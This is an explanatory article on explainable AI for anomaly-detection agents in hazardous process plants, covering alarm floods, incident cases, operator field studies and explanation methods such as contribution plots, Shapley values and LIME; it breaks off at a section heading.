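# Explainable AI for industrial agents: how autonomous agents communicate with human operators in high-risk plants

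## Control rooms, alarms and the AI agents now entering them

Explainable AI for industrial agents is a field of engineering research that aims to make the conclusions of AI software understandable to the people who run hazardous plants such as refineries, chemical works and power stations. The software monitors plant measurements for signs of trouble, suggests remedies and in some places adjusts the process itself. Engineers call such software an agent when it observes the plant, draws conclusions towards a goal, and then either informs people or changes the process. The operator is always a person, working in the control room or out at the equipment. When an agent issues a warning, the operator may have only minutes to decide whether it is real, where the trouble lies and what to do. Control rooms have a long-standing problem with warnings, which affects what the agents now being introduced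 there need to communicate.

### How people run a continuous plant

A continuous plant turns raw material into product day and night. Sensors throughout the plant measure temperature, pressure, flow and level, and control loops make most of the adjustments automatically. For example, one loop might keep a drum half full of liquid. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the reading with the target (the setpoint). If the level is too high, the controller opens the outlet valve a little further, and a moment later it compares again. A large plant has hundreds of these loops. The distributed control system, a network of computers spread across the site, runs them, stores the readings and draws the screens in the control room.

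The shift team supervises all this. Control room operators each look after a section of the plant from a console, mostly by changing setpoints and starting or stopping equipment. Field operators work outside, where they check gauges, turn hand valves and investigate readings that make no sense. Process and maintenance engineers support the shift and usually have more time to think. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021) compares these users by time pressure and expertise. Most of the researchers worked at the research centre of ABB, which sells automation systems. Operators have to respond quickly to short-term problems, and their expertise depends heavily on their own experience in that particular plant. According to the paper, automation handles most of the work while production is stable but offers very little support during start-ups, shutdowns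 and upsets, when people need it most.

Independent protection backs up the control system and the team. Interlocks and shutdown systems work separately from the control system and stop a pump or cut off a feed at a fixed limit, whatever the operator is doing. After them, relief valves vent an overfull or overpressured vessel, often to a flare, the stack where a refinery burns off gas. Shutdown systems and alarms have separate standards. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists BS EN 61511 for shutdown systems and BS EN 62682 for alarms.

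### Alarms and alarm floods

Alarms cover the range between normal control and automatic shutdown, where a person can still correct the problem. An engineer picks a measurement, sets a limit, and configures the control system to sound and flash when the reading crosses it. For example, if a drum is meant to be half full and the shutdown system trips at 95 per cent, the high-level alarm might be set at 80 per cent.

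Setting the limit is the easy part of designing an alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* also calls for a defined response to every alarm, and for limits that leave the operator enough time to carry it out before the plant gets worse. A good alarm is therefore a message whose meaning engineers and operators agreed on in advance. They reach that agreement through what the industry calls "rationalisation", in which a team reviews each alarm, decides whether it is justified, and records why.

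Even a well-founded alarm takes work to answer. In *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, Hollifield, a consultant at PAS, which sells alarm-management services, explains that the operator must detect the alarm, investigate the conditions behind it, decide on an action, take it, and check whether it worked. His example is a high-level alarm on a tank with three inlets and three outlets. Any inlet may be running too fast, any outlet too slowly, or several at once. That makes 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible combinations of faults, and the right action depends on which one has occurred. Hollifield estimates that an operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. An alarm for a stopped pump takes far less time because the response is to restart the pump or start the spare.

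Three documents set the accepted limits on alarm rates: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users; ISA-18.2, an American standard; and IEC 62682, the international standard based on ISA-18.2. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, collects their figures.

| Measure, per operator console | Regarded as good | Regarded as poor |
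|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, steady running | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes, during an upset | 10 or fewer (ISA and IEC); EEMUA's figure is 20 | more than 20 |
| Share of time in alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms standing for a day or so | under 5 (ISA and IEC); under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The usual threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the flood counts as over once the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The steady-state figure of one alarm every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day, assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes on average to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading start to recover. Hollifield gives about 300 a day as the most an operator can manage. These are rules of thumb for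 large plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other sites to calibrate the figures for themselves.

Many plants have missed them. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports a survey of 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group that Honeywell leads. About a third of the consoles averaged under one alarm per ten minutes in normal running, and about another quarter averaged between one and two. The survey is two decades old, but Hollifield also describes sites with thousands of alarms a day. He puts much of the blame on how easy alarms are to create. On the old panel boards, each new alarm needed wiring, a lamp and wall space. In a modern control system, an engineer ticks a box, and a simple temperature sensor may come with a dozen boxes. A few badly configured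 alarms often produce most of the noise, so redesign can remove much of it.

Average alarm rates can also hide dangerous periods. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 0.96 alarms per ten minutes, which was within target, but included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30. If an operator can handle ten alarms every ten minutes, 182 of the alarms in those floods probably went unanswered.

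### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire that put the crude distillation unit out of action. During the morning, staff also shut down all the cracking company's units on the site except the fluidised catalytic cracker. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how pumps in the cracker kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which carried it into a flare line not designed to carry liquid. A pipe failed at the drum that catches liquid ahead of the flare. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped, reached an ignition source some 110 metres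 away and exploded, roughly five hours after the disturbances began. The last fires went out on the Tuesday evening.

The staff had faced a barrage of alarms for those five hours. Besides the alarms, HSE's list of failures includes poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. HSE also found that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective and that the screens gave them no overview of the process. The central fact that morning was a contradiction between readings, with liquid going into a vessel, none coming out, and a valve marked open. An alarm on a single measurement cannot show that contradiction. It can only show that the measurement has crossed its limit, so each further consequence adds another alarm to the list on the operator's screen.

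Alarm floods have remained a problem since the 1990s. On 20 September 2022, a release of naphtha, a light flammable liquid, caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two employees. More than 3,700 alarms had gone off in the preceding twelve hours, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*. That averages about 51 every ten minutes, five times the flood threshold. The federal investigators concluded that the flood overwhelmed and distracted the control room operators and led to delays and errors in responding to critical alarms. They also asked the body behind ISA-18.2 to add targets for the duration, alarm count and peak rate of individual floods, because a plant with a good long-run average can still have a very bad hour. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that the body intends to do so.

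### What a learned detector adds, and what it leaves out

A learned anomaly detector starts from records of the plant where an alarm starts from a limit. Engineers train a model on a long stretch of normal operation, until it can reproduce each measurement from the pattern of all of them together. In service the model receives the current readings x₁, x₂, … and returns the values x̂₁, x̂₂, … that would fit normal running. The gap for each sensor is its reconstruction error, and a common anomaly score simply adds up the squares:

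s = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + …

When s passes a threshold, the software raises an anomaly alert. Other designs compare the current readings with the most similar moments in the plant's history. Both approaches test the whole pattern of readings, so they can detect an anomaly even when no single reading is extreme.

Suppose the current drawn by a pump's motor normally rises and falls with the flow through the pump. Then the current slowly rises while the flow falls. Both readings stay within their limits, so no alarm sounds, but the detector's score rises because the two no longer move together. An experienced operator with both trends on one screen might notice. But a plant can have several hundred signals spread over many screens, and Kotriwala and colleagues call constantly monitoring so much data mentally challenging. A detector can monitor all the signals at once and may catch a fault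 well before any reading crosses its limit.

A model of normal operation might have helped at Milford Haven, since it can learn how the flow into a vessel relates to the flow out and detect a mismatch. It might also have been useless. The storm had disturbed half the site, so the model would probably have scored most of that morning as abnormal, which would have been correct but no help to the operators.

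The score also gives the operator little information. On its own, this single number doesn't show where the problem is, what caused it, how urgent it is or what to do about it, or even whether the fault is in a pump or a sensor. Kotriwala and colleagues describe two consequences of black-box models, whose inner workings people cannot follow. First, nobody has good grounds to trust the result, especially since some models do well in testing because of an unnoticed bias in the data and then fail in the plant. Second, somebody still has to verify, locate and diagnose whatever triggered the model.

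With a fixed-limit alarm, a team worked out much of the interpretation and response beforehand. Nobody can define the response to an anomaly alert in the same way, because the alert is meant to catch patterns nobody listed. So the operator has to interpret it when it appears.

### Agents that advise and agents that act

An advisory agent detects, explains or recommends, and leaves every action to the operator. Commercial assistants that answer operators' questions in ordinary language are advisory agents. An acting agent changes setpoints or valves itself, within limits that people set. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning already do this in a few live plants. Ordinary control loops also move valves automatically, but an engineer can write a loop's rule on one line and predict its next action. This can be harder with an acting agent, which may weigh dozens of measurements by a rule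 that no person wrote.

In 2021 Kotriwala and colleagues expected machine learning in this industry mostly to support decisions for which a human stayed responsible, though they offered this as a thesis that still needed evidence. Governments have since begun to plan for closer involvement. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, issued by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate with NSA (2025) and other security agencies, warns plant owners about models that drift away from the process over time and about AI that bypasses safety procedures. If an advisory agent's model drifts, an operator may still catch the bad advice, but an acting agent with the same fault will already have moved the valve.

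### What "explainable" means

Explainable AI is a set of methods for making a model's outputs understandable to the people who use them. Some models need no extra method because a person can read how they reach a result. Researchers call these models intrinsically interpretable. One example is linear regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Most of the detectors in question are not intrinsically interpretable, so a second procedure has to compute an explanation after the model is built, which is called a post hoc explanation. Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, which suits an engineer who has to approve it. A local explanation covers a single output, such as one alert. Kotriwala and colleagues argue that local explanations matter more in operations, where people are short of time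 and have one decision to make.

The specification also includes the time an explanation takes to compute and the longer time an operator needs to understand it. In 2021, the same team knew of only one publication on explainable AI that had measured how long understanding takes. If an operator has about ten minutes for each alarm in steady operation, an explanation that takes eight minutes to understand uses most of that time. During an alarm flood, the operator has no time to spare, and a puzzling alert adds to the queue.

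Communication becomes a safety matter when a machine judges the state of the plant and a person is responsible for the action. An operator who dismisses a true alert because it came without reasons loses the chance to act while the fault is still small. An operator who acts on a false alert may shut down a healthy unit or push it into start-ups and transitions, where automation helps least. The IChemE guidance warns that, over time, operators who stop believing their alarms get into the habit of ignoring them. Model-predictive control, an older form of automation that plans its moves with a mathematical model of the process, has a similar problem. Kotriwala and colleagues report that operators may lose confidence in it and switch it off, and they expect the same to happen with unexplained machine learning. A persuasive but wrong explanation can also do harm.

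Engineers and researchers hold four views of what an agent should give the operator. The first is that it should show which measurements triggered the alert. The second is that it should trace the disturbance through the process to its cause, and the third is that it should let the operator question it in ordinary language. The fourth is that plants should rely on simple models, good displays and independent protection, and depend less on explanations. They still disagree about whether explanations identify the right cause, whether explanations improve operators' decisions, and whether agents should act on the plant at all.

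## What an operator needs to know to act on an anomaly alert

Whichever of the four views is right, an operator who gets an anomaly alert has to decide whether to act on it. A hypothetical example shows which facts that decision depends on.

### An alert from a coal mill

In a coal-fired power station, a mill grinds coal to powder, and hot air dries the powder and carries it to the burners. Suppose a machine-learning detector monitors five measurements on one mill and raises an anomaly alert, although no measurement has crossed its alarm limit. The detector reports how far each measurement is from its predicted value for normal operation.

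| Measurement | Deviation from expected value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Differential pressure (the pressure the air loses in the mill) | +4 |
| Air flow | −3 |
| Motor current | +2 |
| Outlet temperature | −1 |
| Coal feed | 0 |

One standard deviation is the typical size of the gap between measured and expected values while the mill runs normally. Expressing gaps in standard deviations puts those for pressure and current on the same scale.

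These numbers come from simple physical reasoning, not from a real mill's records. They would fit a mill filling up with coal. Air normally loses less pressure when less of it flows, so a higher pressure loss with a lower flow suggests that something is blocking the air. The motor would have to work harder to turn a fuller mill. With less hot air to dry the coal, the outlet would cool a little.

An experienced operator might guess that much from the table. The guess could still be wrong, and the alert leaves eight questions open:

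- Is it real? A faulty pressure sensor could produce the +4, though it wouldn't raise the motor current. Or the readings could be accurate and the mill healthy, because the station has started burning a coal that was not in the model's training data.
- Where is it? The sensors are on the mill, but the trouble may be in the fan that supplies the air, or in the duct between them.
- What caused it? The mill may be getting more coal than it can grind. Or a damper, a flap that controls the air, may have slipped partly shut, so that too little air carries the powder away and coal builds up. After a while the two faults could produce much the same five numbers.
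- Has it happened before? If the same pattern appeared two weeks ago, somebody may already have found the cause.
- How sure is the agent? The deviations measure how unusual the readings are. They don't give the probability that the mill is blocking.
- What follows if nobody does anything? The mill might clear by itself, or it might block completely and cost the boiler part of its fuel.
- How long is there? Five deviations at one moment don't show how fast they are growing.
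- What should the operator do? Cutting the coal feed might let the mill clear, but if the damper has slipped, someone also has to go out and free it.

Operators can easily read too much certainty into a gap of four standard deviations. If the gaps followed a bell curve and each minute's reading were independent of the last, one healthy signal would stray that far about once every eleven days, and a plant with 300 such signals would get about 27 false leads a day. Real plant data meet neither condition, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The better evidence in the mill alert is that several measurements moved together in directions that make physical sense, which the operator has to notice unaided.

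### What an alarm's documentation already answers

Alarm engineers already have to answer most of these questions before an alarm goes into service. According to *Alarming discoveries* (Hollender, Evans and colleagues, 2016), IEC 62682 requires three things for every alarm: the probable cause, the recommended action, and the consequence of doing nothing or doing the wrong thing. The authors work for ABB and describe the 2014 edition of the standard, which was replaced in 2022. They say that having this information to hand makes operators' actions more consistent and helps inexperienced operators learn.

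The standards also describe a longer document, the alarm response procedure. *Alarm Response Procedures*, by exida, a consultancy that sells alarm-management software, lists nine items that such a procedure typically contains. Three describe the alarm itself (its type, setpoint and class), and the other six cover five of the operator's eight questions.

| The operator's question | Item in the alarm response procedure |
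|---|---|
| Is it real? | none |
| Where is it? | tag name and description |
| What caused it? | potential causes |
| Has it happened before? | none |
| How sure is the agent? | none |
| What follows if nobody acts? | consequence of inaction |
| How long is there? | allowable response time |
| What should the operator do? | operator action |

Some companies fill the first gap. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, a control-system vendor's guide, tells the review team to document "confirmation" alongside cause and corrective action, presumably meaning a check that the alarm is genuine. The other two gaps are reasonable for an ordinary alarm. A reading is either past its limit or it isn't, so there is no degree of certainty to report, and the team may write the procedure before the alarm has any history.

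An anomaly alert has no such document behind it, so it also has no priority. *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (Chemical Engineering Progress, 2017) recommends that engineers set an alarm's priority by the severity of the possible consequences and the time the operator has to respond. An anomaly score includes neither. A deviation of four on a mill with a spare ready may matter less than a deviation of two on a pump without one. An anomaly alert may not need any response, whereas ISA's *Alarm Management Questions That Everyone Asks* includes the need for a timely response in its definition of an alarm.

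The gap matters most for alarms that a site relies on to prevent a major accident. HSE notes that these "highly managed alarms" need more documentation, training and testing than the rest, so an anomaly alert with no documentation is unlikely to qualify. Recurring patterns are easier to deal with. Once engineers have investigated the coal mill pattern and found a slipped damper, they can write down the cause, consequence and action for the next time it appears, as they would for an alarm. The agent then has to recognise the pattern, and the operator has to check that it is the same one.

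### Who is asking, and how much time they have

Which of the eight questions matter most depends on the person's job. In the coal mill example, the control room operator first needs to know whether the problem is real and how long there is to deal with it. The field operator needs to know where to go and what to look for. A maintenance engineer, arriving in the morning, will care more about the cause and whether the problem is likely to recur. A dispatcher, who matches the station's output to demand, mainly wants to know whether the unit can hold its load.

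Kotriwala and colleagues made such differences the basis of five theses about explainable AI in process plants:

1. Operators and engineers won't adopt the technology without explanations.
2. They mostly need explanations of single outputs.
3. The kind of explanation has to suit the time available.
4. It should adapt to the user and the situation.
5. The plant's own experts should be able to correct the system and keep control of it.

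According to the third thesis, an operator needs an explanation first to check that the output is correct and then to choose the right action. An explanation can help with the first without helping with the second. For example, the comparison of expected and measured values on the mill might convince the operator that something is wrong without giving any reason to cut the coal feed rather than open the damper.

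The paper also finds that people in the same job can have different needs in different tasks. During a fault, operators need answers quickly. When the task is to predict equipment failures weeks ahead, operators mostly want to hear about imminent failures, while the maintenance engineer can judge whether the prediction is right. Kotriwala and colleagues based some of this on their experience with industrial projects and wrote that all five theses needed empirical testing.

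The European research project EXPLAIN ran from May 2022 to April 2025, with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden and eight use cases. Researchers at ABB, one of the partners, observed and interviewed operators, then turned what they learned into questions a user might ask. The project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, lists some of these questions, including "Where is the anomaly coming from?" and "How certain is the model prediction?" It concludes that no single kind of explanation is enough, and recommends showing an overview first and letting the user open the details.

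It also separates experts, who want to verify an alert quickly, from less experienced operators, who need guidance on what to do. This distinction is sensible, but the operators who most need a recommendation are also the least able to recognise a bad one.

Time pressure can make even a good overview useless. Hollender and colleagues report that the two operators at Milford Haven received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. At that rate, operators have no time to browse charts of similar past cases. More detail may do harm even in calmer conditions. Kotriwala and colleagues cite an experiment outside the industry in which people were worse at catching a model's large mistakes when the model was more transparent.

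### How operators search for a cause

EXPLAIN's fieldwork in Sweden shows how operators work without an agent to explain anything. *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (Zhang, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes hour-long sessions with ten control room operators during live shifts at two pulp and paper plants. The operators' main concern was the Kappa number, a measure of how much lignin (the substance that binds wood fibres) remains in the pulp. It should stay near 30.

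When Kappa drifted, the operators plotted it on one graph with the variables they thought were related and searched up to the previous eight hours for something that had changed. If they found nothing obvious, they kept the same variables and went back weeks, months or a year to find a similar situation. Then they looked at what the shift had done about it and whether that had worked.

These operators asked whether an anomaly had happened before in order to find out what to do. An agent that retrieves similar cases would speed up a search they already do by hand, but it would have to retrieve the past response and its result along with the readings. Five operators who tried such a prototype liked being able to compare past cases but struggled to tell how similar those cases were to the present one.

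Other explanations fit these habits less well. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a dashboard on 14 control room operators, eight from copper mining and six from pulp production. Its model forecast a key process variable rather than detecting anomalies, so the results apply only partly to anomaly alerts. A grid showed how heavily the model weighted each sensor. Most operators didn't understand the grid at first glance, but it led them to look at the heavily weighted sensors first. Those who knew less about AI often took a high weight to mean that the sensor's variable caused the change. This left the pulp operators puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa, which is normal for a model that extrapolates from recent values.

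Some operators also misread the certainty display, thinking its bands showed the range in which the process should run rather than how precise past forecasts had been. Even after an explanation, they generally didn't use the display to judge the forecast. The guidebook still recommends that agents report their uncertainty. Operators need this information, but a band on a chart may not be an effective way to convey it.

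The list of eight questions leaves out whether the agent has already acted. Most of the 14 operators believed that the model adjusted the important variables by itself to improve the result, and a few thought it could change the process directly. It could do neither. The researchers suggest that operators expected the model to work like the automatic control functions they were used to. This belief might only cause confusion when the model makes a forecast, but a coal mill operator who thinks the agent is already dealing with a blockage may wait while the mill fills up. An advisory agent should therefore make clear that it has taken no action.

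In the same sessions, the researchers tested whether operators used the explanations by covering the forecast with a piece of paper and asking them to predict it from the explanations alone. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 13 people, only four of whom relied on the explanations. The rest went back to the sensors they normally watch. That may reflect the task as much as the display, because predicting where the process is heading is part of an operator's daily work and they already have their own way of doing it.

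### The Boxberg study

EXPLAIN's German partners worked on anomaly alerts at a coal-fired power station in Boxberg run by the energy company LEAG. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* (Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, 2024) describes the dashboard they built for the station's 900-megawatt Unit Q, which four or five operators supervise from a control room around the clock. The operators say that almost nothing happens on a good shift. When something does happen, they rely heavily on experience.

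LEAG supplied ten years of records from the control system, more than three terabytes of sensor readings, alarms and events. To detect anomalies, the researchers used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings. On the dashboard, an operator picks an area of the plant, such as a coal mill, and sees a bar chart of its anomaly scores over time. When the operator selects an anomaly, the finished dashboard offers five kinds of explanation.

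| Explanation | What appears on the screen | What the operators thought |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor contributions | a ring chart of each signal's share in the anomaly | top rating from all respondents |
| Expected trend | the signal's actual course beside the course the model would expect | mostly "absolutely helpful" |
| Related alarms | the number and text of alarms from the same period | between "very useful" and "extremely useful" |
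| Similar cases | earlier anomalies with a similar pattern of errors | helpful above all where someone had already investigated |
| Text summary | a short paragraph that restates the other results | not rated, as the team added it later |

In September 2023 the researchers showed the dashboard to a group of operators at LEAG's training centre and then interviewed five of them individually, for about 15 minutes each. The five included control room and field operators, with experience ranging from a few months to about 40 years. They rated each element from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

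The operators liked the sensor contributions, which the software calculates from each signal's reconstruction error, because these would help them decide where to send the field operator. The expected trend replaced the tedious job of looking up a signal's normal limits in the control system and comparing them with the trend display. The operators also saw value in related alarms, because having the relevant ones in one place would save a search when speed matters. The researchers had doubted that this would add anything, since the control system already displays every alarm. Similar cases reminded the operators of the field operators' logbook, where the record of an old repair might suggest how to fix a new fault.

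The operators also asked for changes. The ring chart labelled sensors with codes from a power-industry naming system, which veterans can read but new field operators may not be able to, so the researchers added a function that translates the codes. The idea for the text summary came from the discussions too. The summary uses rules to fill in a fixed template, for example calling a score "very high" if it is above the 75th percentile. Operators suggested adding a threshold line to the score chart, which each person could adjust, so that nobody would have to keep checking the dashboard.

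The operators worried most about the buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly. The researchers hoped to use the answers to retrain the detector. The operators feared that "chronic dissenters", colleagues who would reject every alert, would train the software to treat true anomalies as false alarms, leaving the next shift with a detector that no longer showed them. They saw a similar problem with written comments, because two operators might leave contradictory explanations of the same event.

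All five agreed that AI should only alert the operator and never intervene by itself. They wanted to judge first whether an anomaly was real. Some faults also don't show up on any screen, and one field operator gave the example of an engine that sounds wrong to a person standing next to it. These views are useful evidence of what some experienced people would accept, but they can't establish whether an agent that intervenes would be safe, since none of the five had the chance to observe one.

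The paper's conclusion that the interviews confirm the value of the explanations is too strong. Five people gave opinions after the developers presented the dashboard to them. The dashboard ran offline on old data, so nobody used it to deal with a live fault, and the researchers didn't measure whether it helped anyone find a cause faster or more often. Other experiments do measure performance.

The ring chart's top rating at Boxberg may not mean that operators understood it. An operator could give it the highest rating and still mistake the largest segment for the cause of the fault. The researchers had explained the dashboard beforehand, whereas operators in Sweden had to describe unaided what a display of sensor weights meant, and most couldn't at first. A ring chart for locating a fault may well be easier to understand than a grid of weights behind a forecast, but the Boxberg interviews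 didn't test that.

The ratings also cover only what was on the screen. For the coal mill, the Boxberg dashboard would help the operator judge whether the anomaly was real, see which sensors were involved and find out whether it had happened before. It would narrow down the cause but not identify it. It doesn't show how sure the model is, what will happen if the operator does nothing, how much time is left or what to do, unless an old logbook entry happens to contain the answer. The last three are standard items in an alarm response procedure. The researchers didn't ask operators to rate the missing information against the ring chart, so the chart's top score doesn't show that operators need that information less.

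## First view: show which measurements raised the alert

The operators at Boxberg gave their highest rating to the chart of sensor contributions. Many engineers would agree that an alert should come with a short list of the measurements behind it, and that people who know the plant can then work out what is wrong. Producing the list takes almost no extra computation, because the detector has already compared every measurement with its expected value. An operator can read it in seconds. If a unit has 300 signals and three of them make up most of the anomaly score, the field operator knows roughly where to start looking.

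A list of the measurements that raised an alert needs very little data. Software that names the fault itself has to learn from past examples of that fault, which are scarce because engineers design and control plants to stay in normal operation. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) calls charts of this kind by far the most popular way to find the cause of an alarm in statistical monitoring, partly because they work without any records of faults.

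*Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (Nor, Pedapati and Muhammad, 2021) reviewed 35 papers on equipment health and found that explanation methods often did part of the diagnosis, since diagnosing a fault largely means finding the measurements responsible for it. Explanations also matter for security. In Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, Daisuke Mashima of the Singapore University of Technology and Design says that helping operators pinpoint the cause of an anomaly is as important as detecting it.

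### Contribution plots

The basic method predates today's AI. In the 1990s, engineers already monitored plants with statistics that condensed many measurements into one or two numbers. When one of these numbers crossed its limit, they often struggled to find the source of the problem. Miller, Swanson and Heckler (1998), in *Contribution plots*, called this difficulty the "missing link" in multivariate quality control and proposed a simple chart to address it.

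The usual starting point is principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many correlated measurements in a few numbers called components. An engineer collects records of normal running and scales each measurement using its average and standard deviation. PCA then finds the combinations of measurements that account for most of the normal variation. In a coal mill, one component might follow the load, because coal feed, air flow and motor current all rise when the boiler needs more fuel. For each new set of readings, the software calculates the components and rebuilds every measurement from them alone. In normal running, the rebuilt values x̂_j are close to the readings x_j.

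The squared prediction error is the anomaly score from the first section under its statistical name:

SPE = Σ (x_j − x̂_j)²

Each sensor's contribution is its term in the sum, and a contribution plot shows these terms as bars.

| Measurement | Deviation | Squared deviation | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential pressure | +4 | 16 | 53% |
| Air flow | −3 | 9 | 30% |
| Motor current | +2 | 4 | 13% |
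| Outlet temperature | −1 | 1 | 3% |
| Coal feed | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | | 30 | |

Pressure and air flow together make up 83% of the score, so the operator would look at those two first. Squaring removes the signs, so a pressure four standard deviations too low would get the same 53%, although it would suggest a different fault. The display therefore also has to show whether each measurement is too high or too low.

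PCA monitoring uses a second statistic, Hotelling's T², which measures how far the plant has moved from the centre of normal operation. If the station raises its load beyond anything in the training records, and all the mill's signals rise in step, T² goes up while SPE may stay low. *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring* (Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde, 2000) explains that the model still holds in this case. A high SPE means something has happened that the model doesn't describe. Software can show how much each sensor contributed to either statistic, but an operator also needs to know which statistic raised the alert, because an unusual load and a broken relationship between signals call for different checks.

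Some measurements also have large errors when nothing is wrong, because the model never reproduces them well. Westerhuis and colleagues therefore give each bar its own limit, calculated from normal operation. Without such limits, a noisy measurement can hide a small but real fault in a usually steady one. Commercial software has long included contribution plots, and SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* documents them as one way to diagnose points outside the control limits.

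### Errors from an autoencoder

PCA can only learn straight-line relationships, but many relationships in a plant are curved. The pressure lost in a duct, for example, rises roughly with the square of the air flow. In *Explainable AI for trustworthy intelligent process monitoring*, Johannssen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that the assumptions behind statistical control charts often fail in complex, changing processes, and that AI-based charts can cope better. But these charts are black boxes, so Johannssen and colleagues want explanation methods built into them. Each more powerful model has brought back the 1998 problem of linking an alert to the measurements that raised it.

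An autoencoder does the same job as PCA with a neural network. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the readings into fewer numbers, and its second half, the decoder, estimates the original readings from them. Training adjusts the network to reduce the gap between input and output on records of normal running. Because the compressed version has fewer numbers than the input, the network can't just copy the readings and has to use the relationships between measurements, including curved ones.

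Each sensor has its own error, as in PCA. At Boxberg, Dix and colleagues added up each signal's errors over the anomaly's time window and showed the totals as segments of the ring chart. This doesn't require running the model again, which helps when alerts arrive quickly.

### Shapley values and LIME

A sensor's error can be misleading, because one bad reading may affect the expected values of the others. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) proposed instead dividing the anomaly score among the sensors using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds.

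Let d be the number of sensors and v(S) the score when the software uses only the sensors in a group S. The Shapley value of sensor i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − 1 − |S|)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of sensors in the group. The second bracket is the change in the score when sensor i joins the group. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the whole sum equal to the average change over all possible orders in which the sensors could join. The values of all the sensors add up to the score, less whatever it would be with no sensors at all.

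The difficulty lies in v(S), because a model built for five inputs won't run on four. "Removing" a sensor can mean at least three things:

- Engineers can train a new model without it. That requires a separate model for every group, or 32 groups for five sensors, counting the empty one.
- The software can fill in values from normal records, regardless of what the remaining sensors show.
- It can fill in only values that are likely given the remaining readings. Takeishi recommends this for correlated sensors and shows how to calculate it exactly for PCA.

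Shapley values can depend heavily on how the software replaces a removed reading. Suppose two thermometers on one pipe normally agree, but the first now reads four standard deviations above average and the second reads exactly average. A PCA model with one component reconstructs both readings as two standard deviations above average, so each has a squared error of 4, and the score, their sum, is 8. If the software replaces a removed reading with that thermometer's average, the first thermometer gets a Shapley value of 8 and the second gets 0. If it uses the likely value given the other reading, each gets 4.

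The 8–0 split is correct only if the first thermometer is faulty. The pipe may instead have heated up while the second thermometer stuck at its old reading. The two readings alone don't show which thermometer is right, and an even split at least doesn't hide that uncertainty. With more sensors, the other readings may show which thermometer is wrong. Takeishi altered single values in a car data set with 11 features, and the Shapley values identified the altered feature more often than the raw errors did. In one trial, the altered feature was a car's weight, but the largest raw error was in engine size.

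For the coal mill, Shapley values might add nothing to the raw errors. If the expected values stayed fixed, removing a sensor would only delete its term from the sum, and the Shapley values would again be 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0. They differ from the raw errors only to the extent that one reading affects another's expected value.

Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) used that influence directly in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. One of them, Kernel SHAP, works with any model. Because 300 sensors form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ groups, too many to test, it uses only a sample of them. Antwarg and colleagues took the features with the largest errors and calculated which other inputs had pushed each expected value away from the measurement or towards it. On the mill, the low air flow would push the expected pressure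 down, away from the high reading. The explanation would be that the pressure is too high *for this air flow*, which is closer to how an operator thinks than a percentage. The team developed the method to monitor costs at a car manufacturer, so operators haven't tried it on a plant alert.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the readings, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Each coefficient shows how strongly the score responds to a small change in one sensor's reading. If the expected values are fixed, the coefficients in the mill example would be about 8, −6, 4, −2 and 0, or twice the deviations. If a display converted their sizes into percentages, pressure would get 40%, compared with 53% in the contribution plot. Both figures are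 correct, but they measure different things, and an operator who sees only "pressure, 40%" can't tell which one it is.

### Expected trends and true counterfactuals

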